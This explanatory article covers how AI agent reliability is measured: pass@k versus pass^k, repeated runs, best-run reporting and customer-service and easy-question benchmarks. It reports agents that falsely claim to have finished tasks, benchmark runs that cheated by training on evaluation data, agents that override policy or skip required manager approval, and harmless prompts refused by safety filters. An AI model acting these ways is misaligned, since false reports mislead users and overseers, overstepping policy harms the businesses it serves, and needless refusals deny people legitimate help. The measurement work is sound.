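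Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found the same pattern in real results. They repeated 50 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam five times with each of five agents. When the repeats of a recorded pass disagreed, their average was below the recorded score for every agent. Scores for recorded failures rose in the same way, and over all tasks the changes nearly cancelled out. The researchers acknowledge that the direction of these changes is largely built in, because the score for a full pass has almost no room to rise and the score for a failure can't fall. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents got worse.

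The share of passed tasks that a model passes in every run is more informative. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 every time. Depending on the score, it solved 28% of the tasks (at least one of five), 19% (average run) or 14% (all five). A reader who sees one recorded pass cannot tell whether the task is one of the 12 that the model passed every time or one of the 12 that it passed only sometimes.

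Newer agents have the same problem. Sediqin and colleagues also examined public runs of five agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 command-line tasks. Of 180 passes on the first run, 68 were on tasks that the same agent failed at least once in five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, it was 21 of 43. The averages imply that a new run would repeat about 81% of the 180 passes, so a recorded pass is decent but not conclusive evidence that an agent can do the task again.

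Five runs are too few to measure instability precisely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks. When the researchers repeated 50 of those tasks in a second campaign with the same settings, results varied on 46%.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 284 software tasks, such as answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganizing code. Agents passed two to three times as many tasks at least once (pass@3) as they passed on all three attempts (pass^3). GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 43.5% of single attempts but passed all three on only 29.2% of tasks, so about a third of its successes were on tasks that it also failed at least once. That share was more than half for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed 31.6% of single attempts and all three on 14.4% of tasks.

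The drop can be much smaller. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models five times per task on long sequences of calls to other programs. For the leading models, the share of tasks passed all five times was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average score, compared with 26.3 points below for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. An agent's consistency depends on the tasks as well as the model, so a developer can't use a figure from another benchmark.

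### Reporting the best run

When a developer runs a benchmark several times and publishes only the highest score, luck inflates the result. An agent with a 2% chance of solving each task in a 50-task benchmark solves one task per run on average, for a score of 2%. In the best of ten runs, it solves 2.7 tasks on average, for a score of 5.4%. A user who runs the agent once still has a 2% chance of success on each task.

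The published figure would look like an ordinary pass@1, because it does come from a single attempt per task. (Pass@10 would be 18.3%, but its name at least tells the reader that the agent had ten tries.)

The effect is smaller on a large benchmark but can still exceed the gains that developers announce. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% over its ten runs at the recommended temperature, and its best run scored 26.4%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of three runs is on average 1.3 points too high, the best of five 1.7 and the best of ten 2.3. Picking the best run therefore overstates the true rate more as the number of runs grows, whereas averaging them all gives a more accurate estimate. A developer who tries ten minor variations of an agent, once each, and publishes the highest score makes the same mistake.

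Choosing the highest-scoring run can also mean choosing one that cheated. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They ran each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were all among those ten.

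Once the rule-breaking runs are excluded, choosing the best of several attempts makes sense for the user, who can keep the winning program and discard the rest. In the flight experiment, the best of three attempts improved on the starting program by about 30% more than a single attempt did. The gain was real, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the winner on one set of flights and scored it on another. Developers can do the same for benchmark scores by picking the best version of an agent on some runs and then publishing its average over fresh ones.

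A few attempts were enough to find a better program but not to rank the agents. Runs of the same combination typically differed more than the averages of the six combinations did. When two agents using the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

### How many runs are enough, and what they cost

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference a developer wants to detect. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

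16 × σ²/Δ²

runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* lists the results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in its experiments.

| True difference | Runs per agent, σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
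| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, which gets expensive. GPT-5.4 cost about $1.90 per attempt on the question-answering and test-writing tasks in *SWE Atlas*. At that price, running two agents once each on 500 tasks costs $1,900. Detecting a two-point difference would cost about $17,000, and a one-point difference about $68,000. The KTH researchers accept that expense is a valid concern, particularly for universities, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. They don't estimate that cost, so their argument is hard to assess. It is surely right for a company choosing an agent for thousands of programmers, but much less obviously so for a student testing an idea.

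Repeating only the tasks whose results vary takes fewer attempts than repeating every task. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, used 42 tasks and repeated only the unstable ones. Its 111 attempts gave a steadier overall score than three attempts at every task, which would have taken 126. However, the researchers identified the unstable tasks from eight earlier rounds, or 336 attempts. This method is therefore worthwhile only for a team that will use the same tasks for many comparisons.

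Another compromise is to measure run-to-run variation once and reuse the estimate. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each unmodified agent three times, then judged most modifications from single runs against that variation. This assumes that modifying an agent doesn't change how much its results vary, so the study repeated runs of nine modified versions to check.

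Running fewer tasks to allow more repeats is riskier. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) estimates what share of a benchmark's tasks is needed to reach the same verdict on two agents as the full set. The share was 15% for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and 90% for SWE-bench Verified.

A small number of attempts is more useful for finding failures than for measuring a failure rate. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly chooses the customer-service scenarios most likely to reveal a serious failure. With 50 attempts, it found 86% of the failures that a perfect search could have found, weighted by the harm they would do, compared with 25% when the attempts were spread evenly. But because the method selects scenarios where serious failures are likely, the failure rate among those 50 attempts would greatly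 overstate the agent's usual failure rate.

Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with two or three runs, which are enough to estimate roughly how much of the uncertainty comes from the runs and how much from the choice of problems. Further runs make more sense when new problems are expensive to write and check. In their problem set, five runs per problem would be the best use of a budget if adding a problem cost about 88 times as much as one attempt.

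Some benchmarks already repeat runs routinely. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five attempts per task. Teams that can't afford this can still publish a single run, provided they don't read much into small differences. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web applications, ran the commercial models three times and the open ones once. The scores of two commercial models differed by 0.001, while each model's score typically varied by 0.025 between runs, and the paper describes the gap as noise.

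## Customer-service agents that must succeed every time

Developers of coding agents repeat runs mainly to average out luck. In customer service, every run is a different customer, so even one unlucky run matters. Yao and colleagues at the customer-service software company Sierra therefore created pass^k for their 2024 benchmark τ-bench.

### Grading a conversation by the records it leaves

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set in an airline. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and GPT-4 plays the customer from a private brief. One brief describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. Yao and colleagues wrote each brief so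 that only one outcome is correct under the policy. In this task, the agent passes if the water bottle's return is the only change to the database and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation itself can take any route.

This check is fast and objective, but it can pass an agent that broke the rules on the way. For example, the agent might return the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm, which the policy requires.

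The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of single attempts in the shop and 35.2% at the airline, for an average of 48.2%. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. Those scores are out of date, but agents still make the same kinds of mistakes. Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failed shop conversations. In a little over half, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it did something the policy ruled out, and in the rest it left part of the request undone. One customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should have listed both items before making the exchange. It exchanged one immediately and then could not exchange the other.

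### Estimating the chance of repeated success

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k with the same counting argument as the pass@k estimator, but count the batches of k attempts that contain only successes. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which the evaluator then averages over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 62%.

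For k = 8, just one of the 45 possible batches contains only successes, so the estimate drops to 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents, uses this example and interprets the result as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is much too pessimistic, because if the agent's true success rate is 80%, it will serve all eight users with this request correctly 16.8% of the time. Like the pass@k estimator, this one is unbiased but very imprecise when k is close to n.

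Putting the observed success rate into the formula p^k gives an estimate that is too high on average, even though the 16.8% it would give here looks like a better answer. The same shortcut makes pass@k too low. If an agent has a 90% success rate on a task and an evaluator makes 20 attempts, the true pass^20 is 12%, but these plug-in estimates average 26%.

### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

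Microsoft's ThinkingBox, released in August 2026 and later expanded to 18 models, applies τ-bench's approach on a larger scale. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes 507 tasks at five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a digital bank and a consulting firm. The records are synthetic, but the tasks follow patterns found in confidential support cases from real businesses. The policies are up to 3,700 words long.

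Each model made 20 attempts at every task, 10,140 in total, and each attempt began with a fresh copy of the records. GPT-5.4-mini played a cooperative customer who disclosed some facts only if the agent asked for them. Software compared the final records with the correct ones. An attempt failed if a required change was missing or wrong, or if the agent had changed anything else. In 30 tasks, a model also checked the agent's last message, for instance to see whether it had warned the customer that a room preference wasn't guaranteed.

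| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Solved 1–19 times | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% | 58 | 347 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
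| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

The ranking depends heavily on which score is used. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Kimi-K3, an open model, solved 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but solved only 68 of them every time. Its reliability gap is 80 percentage points, compared with 32 for Claude Opus 5 and 25 for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi-K3 may also solve some of those 476 tasks very rarely. A task that a model solves once in fifty attempts on average has a 33% chance of being solved at least once in 20 attempts.

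The pass^20 column gives the share of tasks that each model passed in all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues mostly report plug-in estimates instead, because the strict count gives a task with 19 successes the same zero as a task with none. Their plug-in estimates are 17.6% for Kimi-K3 and 30.6% for GPT-5.4. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5%, equals the strict count and is probably not a plug-in estimate. Their table therefore favors Kimi-K3 by four points in a comparison with Opus 5.

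In November 2026, Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* gave the strict counts and added a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its pass@1 was 67.2%, slightly higher than Opus 5's, and both models passed 241 tasks every time. These may not be the same tasks, since Opus 5.5 did better on hotel bookings and worse at the consulting firm.

### Why multiplying the average misleads

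A reader who knows only that Claude Opus 5 passes 66.5% of attempts might estimate its chance of 20 successes by multiplying:

0.665^20 = 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The measured pass^20 is more than 1,600 times the figure obtained by multiplication, which assumes that Opus 5 has a 66.5% chance of passing each task on any attempt. If it did, the expected number of tasks passed on all 20 attempts would be about 0.15 out of 507, and the expected number failed on all 20 would be close to zero. Opus 5 actually passed every attempt on 241 tasks and failed every attempt on 106. Its results varied only on the remaining 160 tasks, where it succeeded on about 60% of attempts.

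As with pass@k, the evaluator should apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. The average can never be lower than pass@1 raised to the power k or higher than pass@1, so a model with a pass@1 of 66.5% could have a pass^20 anywhere from 0.03% to 66.5%. Calculating pass^k from pass@1 alone would also have misled readers of τ-bench. GPT-4o's pass@1 of 61.2% on the shop tasks implies a pass^8 of 2% if every task is equally hard, but the measured figure was nearly 25%.

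Multiplying the average success rate by itself for each customer gives the right answer when each request is drawn at random from all 507 tasks. With 20 such customers, the chance that Opus 5 serves all of them correctly is about 0.03%, because some will almost certainly bring a request that it never handles properly. If all 20 bring the same randomly chosen request, the chance is about 47.5%. AgentWorld's "eight users in a row" therefore needs the added condition that all eight want the same thing.

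### Failures that look like success

An agent can make a mistake that the customer can't see. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room, away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

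Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models to measure how often a failure looks like a finished task. In 85% of them, the agent ended the conversation with a message that signalled completion and asked no question. In 67%, it had also used at least one tool that changes records, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. A manager who reviewed only the transcripts and tool logs would find little wrong with these conversations, but the records were wrong in nearly all of them. In 43% of all failures, the agent had made a change it shouldn't have, and in 25% it had not made a required change.

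Sometimes the agent makes a false report and the customer believes it. At the invented bank, a support lead named Daniel has read-only access to an administration panel and asks for permission to make changes. The agent tries to grant it but gets an error because he already has access to the panel. The agent should remove his read-only access and then grant the higher level. Instead, it replies that it has updated his access.

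In other cases the customer gets what they asked for at the company's expense. Maria is a week late with a $210 insurance payment and wants an extension. She has had two payment arrangements in the past year, the most the policy allows for a customer like her. The agent looks up how many she has had, grants her a third and closes the ticket. Microsoft's November article describes a traveller who wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, a change that requires a manager's approval. The open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts.

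However, the 85% figure isn't the share of failures that left a customer satisfied. Some of those conversations ended with a refusal, which the customer would hardly count as a success. Others failed over details the customer would never see. For instance, a customer who asked about a missing parcel received the correct status of her ticket, but the attempt failed because the agent should also have put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated. ThinkingBox is therefore stricter than a customer in some ways and more lenient in others. On 477 of the 507 tasks, nobody grades the final message, so an agent that updates the records correctly and then misinforms the customer still passes.

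These hidden failures are the main reason pass@20 is of little use for customer service. Kimi-K3's 93.9% would help a company only if something could pick out the correct attempt. ThinkingBox can do this because its designers wrote down the correct final records for each task in advance, but nobody has done so for a live request. A second attempt on live records also starts with whatever the first one changed. If the agent has wrongly paid out a refund, the money is already gone.

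### Who needs twenty successes

A customer with one request needs only one success, so a score that requires 20 in a row is arbitrary from the customer's point of view. Pass@1 is the relevant score for that customer because, as Yao and colleagues wrote, a real agent has only one chance to serve the user. Someone with a random ThinkingBox request would barely notice the difference between Claude Opus 5 (66.5%) and GPT-5.4 (65.4%).

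Pass@1 also matters to a company that sends every request to the agent, because it determines the total number of failures. Opus 5 would get about 335 of 1,000 random requests wrong, even if its failures were spread evenly across all kinds of request. For this company, GPT-5.4 is a better choice than GPT-6 Astra because it would get about 70 more of the 1,000 requests right.

Consistency becomes valuable when the company can choose which requests to give the agent. Suppose it tests the agent 20 times on each kind of request, assigns it only the kinds it passed every time, and leaves the rest to staff. If ThinkingBox's tasks represented the company's workload, Claude Opus 5 could handle 241 of the 507 kinds, GPT-6 Astra 231 and GPT-5.4 only 128. GPT-6 Astra would be a much better choice than GPT-5.4, even though its average is seven points lower, because its failures are concentrated in kinds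 of request that the company can identify and leave to staff, whereas GPT-5.4 fails occasionally on most kinds.

Microsoft warns, though, that 20 successful attempts are "not a guarantee about attempt 21". An agent with a 95% success rate on a task passes 20 attempts in a row 36% of the time, so Opus 5's 241 tasks probably include some on which it occasionally fails. For any one task, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%. Showing that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of attempts takes about 300 successes in a row, which may be worth doing for refunds but not for changes of address.

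The company also has to define the kinds of request narrowly enough. Maria's request differs from a permissible one only in the number of extensions she has already had. An agent that grants every extension would pass all 20 attempts with a customer who qualifies and fail all 20 with Maria. If the company tested only the customer who qualifies, it would conclude that the agent can handle all requests for payment extensions, and the agent would then grant one to everyone who asked.

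Microsoft divides the cost of each model's full set of attempts by the number of tasks that the model passed every time. The result is $6.80 for GPT-5.4, $7.45 for GPT-6 Astra, $13.30 for Claude Opus 5 and $20.68 for Kimi-K3. These figures are better understood as the one-off cost of finding a task that the agent can handle than as the price of consistency, which is how Microsoft presents them. After that, each attempt by Opus 5 costs about 32 cents on average. The figures are estimates from list prices and leave out the cost of the simulated customer and of the damage done by failures.

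### What makes an agent inconsistent

A company could hand over more requests to an agent if it knew why attempts at the same task turn out differently. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. On the benchmark OSWorld, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times. The researchers tested randomness, vague instructions and changes of plan as possible causes.

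To remove randomness from the model, the researchers set the temperature to zero and used arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size. The share of tasks that succeeded three times out of three (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. All three models still solved some tasks only some of the time, perhaps because the computer did not respond in exactly the same way on each run. Even purely cosmetic changes to the environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

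Vague instructions were a larger problem. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state explicitly what counted as success. They also tried keeping the original instructions and allowing up to five retries after a failure, with or without a simulated user explaining what had gone wrong.

| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
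| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single attempt with clear instructions worked slightly better than up to five retries without an explanation. Part of the gain may come from telling the agent how it would be scored, because the researchers took their clarifications from the scoring program. Still, a company knows what outcome it wants and can write it into the policy. Retries would be harder to reproduce in customer service because someone has to notice each failure.

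Reusing plans gave mixed results. The researchers summarized what had worked in earlier attempts, gave the agent this summary as a plan, and refined it after further attempts. When added to the clearer instructions, the plans raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but lowered Claude's by about one point.

In ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues classified an average of 80% of each model's failures as tool errors or failed lookups from which the agent didn't recover, as in Daniel's case. That share is probably too high, because they gave each failure only one label and looked for tool errors first. Microsoft suggests giving agents fewer tools, retrying only after errors that a retry can fix, and requiring a person's approval for changes that are hard to undo. It hasn't measured how much any of these would help.

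Some inconsistency comes from the test itself. Li and colleagues counted technical faults, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts. Faults in 1% of attempts would hardly affect pass@1, but they would spoil 18% of otherwise perfect runs of 20 attempts.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Li and colleagues had two models review 19,390 of its replies for contradictions and for invented claims that could affect the outcome. The models flagged 6.3%, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. In samples of 1,000 conversations per agent, the models flagged about 53 replies to GPT-5.4 and nine to Claude Opus 5. The customer's mistakes may therefore explain part of the difference in consistency between these two agents, unless GPT-5.4 caused them by asking for facts that weren't in the customer's brief. Real customers misremember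 things and change their minds, which the simulated one was not supposed to do, so an agent's consistency could easily be lower in practice.

### Training an agent to repeat its successes

Microsoft also used ThinkingBox's automatic checks as the reward in reinforcement learning, training Qwen3.8-27B on 187 tasks that are not in the benchmark.

| Qwen3.8-27B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
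| pass@1 | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved all 20 times | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

The model became much more consistent without solving a wider range of tasks, which is the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics and code. In the hotel task, it now left the booking alone in all 20 attempts, and it passed 19 of them. (In the other, it forgot to add a tag.)

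The training mainly made frequent successes dependable. Microsoft kept only tasks that the original model seemed to solve between 8% and 90% of the time, so it would normally have dropped a task that the model solved once in fifty tries. Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on ThinkingBox, point out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training. A developer may therefore be able to use Kimi-K3's long list of tasks solved at least once to decide where to start, but can't tell from it how many of them the model could learn to solve every time.

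## Easy questions asked again and again

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 of these questions to 18 models, six times each. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Under a rule that requires 16 right answers out of 16, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

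### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

The 544 questions, or prompts, form 136 families of four. The researchers wrote one prompt, called the seed, and then three variants that test the same skill at about the same difficulty. In one family, every prompt comes with a picture of coloured lettering. The seed asks for the colour of the second letter in each word, and the variants ask about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant. The pictures and the right answers change too. Pictures appear in 79 of the families, and the other 57 contain only text.

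Family pass^4 extends the pass^k of the customer-service tests to a whole family. It is the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 attempts when it makes four at each of the four prompts. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of successes in six attempts at each prompt, the estimate is

family pass^4 ≈ [C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)^4.

A model that gets all 24 recorded attempts right scores 100% for that family. One wrong answer cuts the score to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible batches of four attempts at that prompt contain no wrong answer. Three wrong answers to the same prompt cut it to zero.

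Family pass@4 is the generous counterpart, which gives credit if at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 100% |
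| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

The difference between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model.

### How 6.6 points become 29.4

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Inconsistency on the same prompt explains little of this growth, since the gap is only 9.7 points on pass^4, which covers four attempts at one prompt. Most of the growth comes from combining four different prompts. Raising each model's pass^4 to the fourth power gives 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 59% for Claude Opus 5.5, close to the measured family scores of 92.4% and 63.0%.

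Two models that never change their answers would show much the same effect. Suppose one fails the same 2% of prompts every time and the other fails the same 9%, with the failures scattered at random among the families. The first model gets 92% of families entirely right and the second gets 69%, so a difference of 7 points grows to about 24.

Raising each model's single-attempt rate to the 16th power would give 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 23% for Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures are far too low because failures recur on the same prompts, as with the business tasks.

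Refusals account for some of the difference. Anthropic's safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts, and a few other attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer. If all of these counted as correct, the model's family pass^4 would be 67.4%, which is 25 points behind. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the prompts are harmless. That seems right, since a user whose prompt is refused gets no answer.

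### Inconsistency or missing ability

Family pass@4 is too generous to support Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. They reason that the models solve nearly every family at least once, but a model can get full credit for a family by solving one of its four prompts, even if it fails the other three every time.

For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-prompt scores suggest that most of the 7.6-point family gap comes instead from prompts that it reliably gets wrong. Its pass@4 on single prompts is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, a reliability gap of only 0.4 points. The published scores imply that it failed 11 prompts on all six attempts, had mixed results on three and solved the other 530 every time.

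Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, has a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%, so it often gets a prompt right on one attempt and wrong on the next. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest from prompts with mixed results.

The model probably solves some of the prompts in the "always failed" half occasionally, since a model that succeeds once in fifty tries will fail six in a row 89% of the time.

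Comparing prompts in the same family gives better evidence that the models have the basic skills. For each of the top 12 models, in between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure, all the failures were on one prompt and the model solved the other three on all six attempts. A model that couldn't identify colours at all should instead fail every prompt about coloured letters.

Different models often fail on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three prompts combined. The researchers had checked that this variant was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the others. Something about it is hard for models from rival companies, though to a person it looks like the same task.

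This makes it risky to assume that a model that handles one example can handle the next. The variants also change the pictures and details, so they don't show how much wording alone matters. *FormInv* (2026) comes closer to isolating wording by testing whether models judge a mathematical statement the same way after it is reworded. All nine models had inconsistency scores of at least 17% on 100 hard theorems, and inconsistency was lower on easier statements. More accurate models were also more consistent on the easier set, but that relationship did not hold across both levels of difficulty.

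### Why more reasoning helps with text but not much with pictures

About 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' tests were errors of visual perception. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Of 303 miscounts, 173 were near misses, typically off by one. The models also repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

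These shares are approximate because an AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the errors, reading one wrong answer for each model and prompt. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause 84% of the time and found almost the same share of perception errors. Prompts with pictures make up 58% of all prompts but account for 73% of the errors, which implies that models failed them roughly twice as often as text prompts.

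Models also do badly on visual puzzles from other researchers. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 puzzles, including some that require counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% on single attempts at the Google DeepMind questions, so a good score on those questions doesn't mean that a model sees as well as a person. Newer models may do better on the puzzles.

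Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much they write. Moving GPT-6.2 Astra from the low setting to the highest one tested left its pass@4 at 97.9% but raised its pass^4 from 90.7% to 97.5%. The extra reasoning therefore solved almost no new prompts, but it made the model reliable on prompts it had solved only some of the time. Family pass^4 rose from 74.3% to 92.4%, although the model wrote only about 200 tokens of reasoning per answer on average.

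The benefit was much larger for arithmetic, sorting and other tasks with symbols and rules than for vision tasks. The table gives family pass^4 at the low setting and the highest setting tested.

| Model | Maths and symbols, low | Maths and symbols, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
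| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |

Across all 18 models, high effort raised family pass^4 by an average of 28.5 points on tasks with strict instructions but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. A likely reason is that a model can check a procedure, such as reversing a string of letters, by writing out each step. If it has misread a picture, the later steps start from the wrong information.

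More reasoning isn't always worth paying for, even on text. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well overall at the low setting, where it averaged 787 reasoning tokens instead of 9,852. In *FormInv*, the two most consistent of the nine models on hard theorems were reasoning models, but reasoning had no systematic effect on the easier ones.

Extra reasoning also helps less with trick questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 of them, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Extra reasoning raised overall accuracy by only about three points and lowered it on some types of question. The share of questions that a model got right every time was 6 to 16 points below its average accuracy. That difference is hard to interpret because the paper reports that each model answered every question ten times but also gives a total that implies three.

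### A test built from failures

Google DeepMind's researchers chose prompts that models had failed, so the failure rates in their test don't describe ordinary use. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they chose variants in a similar way with seven models. They also looked for "shock value", meaning failures that would seem absurd for such capable models. When they cut each family from five prompts to four, they dropped a variant with a suspected flaw if there was one, and otherwise the one that was easiest for models.

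Some prompts probably entered the collection by bad luck. If all five models had a 98% success rate on a question, the chance of at least one failure in their 20 combined attempts would still be about one in three. Other prompts are hard for nearly every model. The collection mixes both kinds, and nobody knows how its average difficulty compares with that of everyday questions.

Kelly and colleagues point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't remove the bias, because new models often fail on the same prompts as old ones. The next version will probably have the same bias. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a public contest, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models get wrong.

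Rojas also warns that a model with a single-attempt success rate of 96% to 98% could fail most multi-step tasks as its errors compound. At those rates, the chance of at least one error would pass 50% after 17 to 35 steps. But this assumes that errors are as likely at each step as on the test questions, which the researchers selected because they produced errors.

Models had failed simple questions in tests without this kind of selection. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took questions from 15 existing benchmarks and corrected or removed those with wrong or ambiguous answers. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems. Those models are now old, so the study doesn't show how often current ones fail.

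Wrong answer keys matter even more under the 16-out-of-16 rule. If the reference answer to one prompt is wrong, every model that answers it correctly loses the whole family, or 0.7 points. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it classified about 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. That rate is low, but GPT-6.2 Astra's entire shortfall is only about ten families, so two or three wrong answer keys could explain a noticeable part of it.

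### How reliable people are

The people in the study made mistakes too. Four raters answered each seed once, without a calculator or other tools. On the 136 seeds in the final benchmark, they were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on single attempts, but the models' scores also include the variants, which no rater saw.

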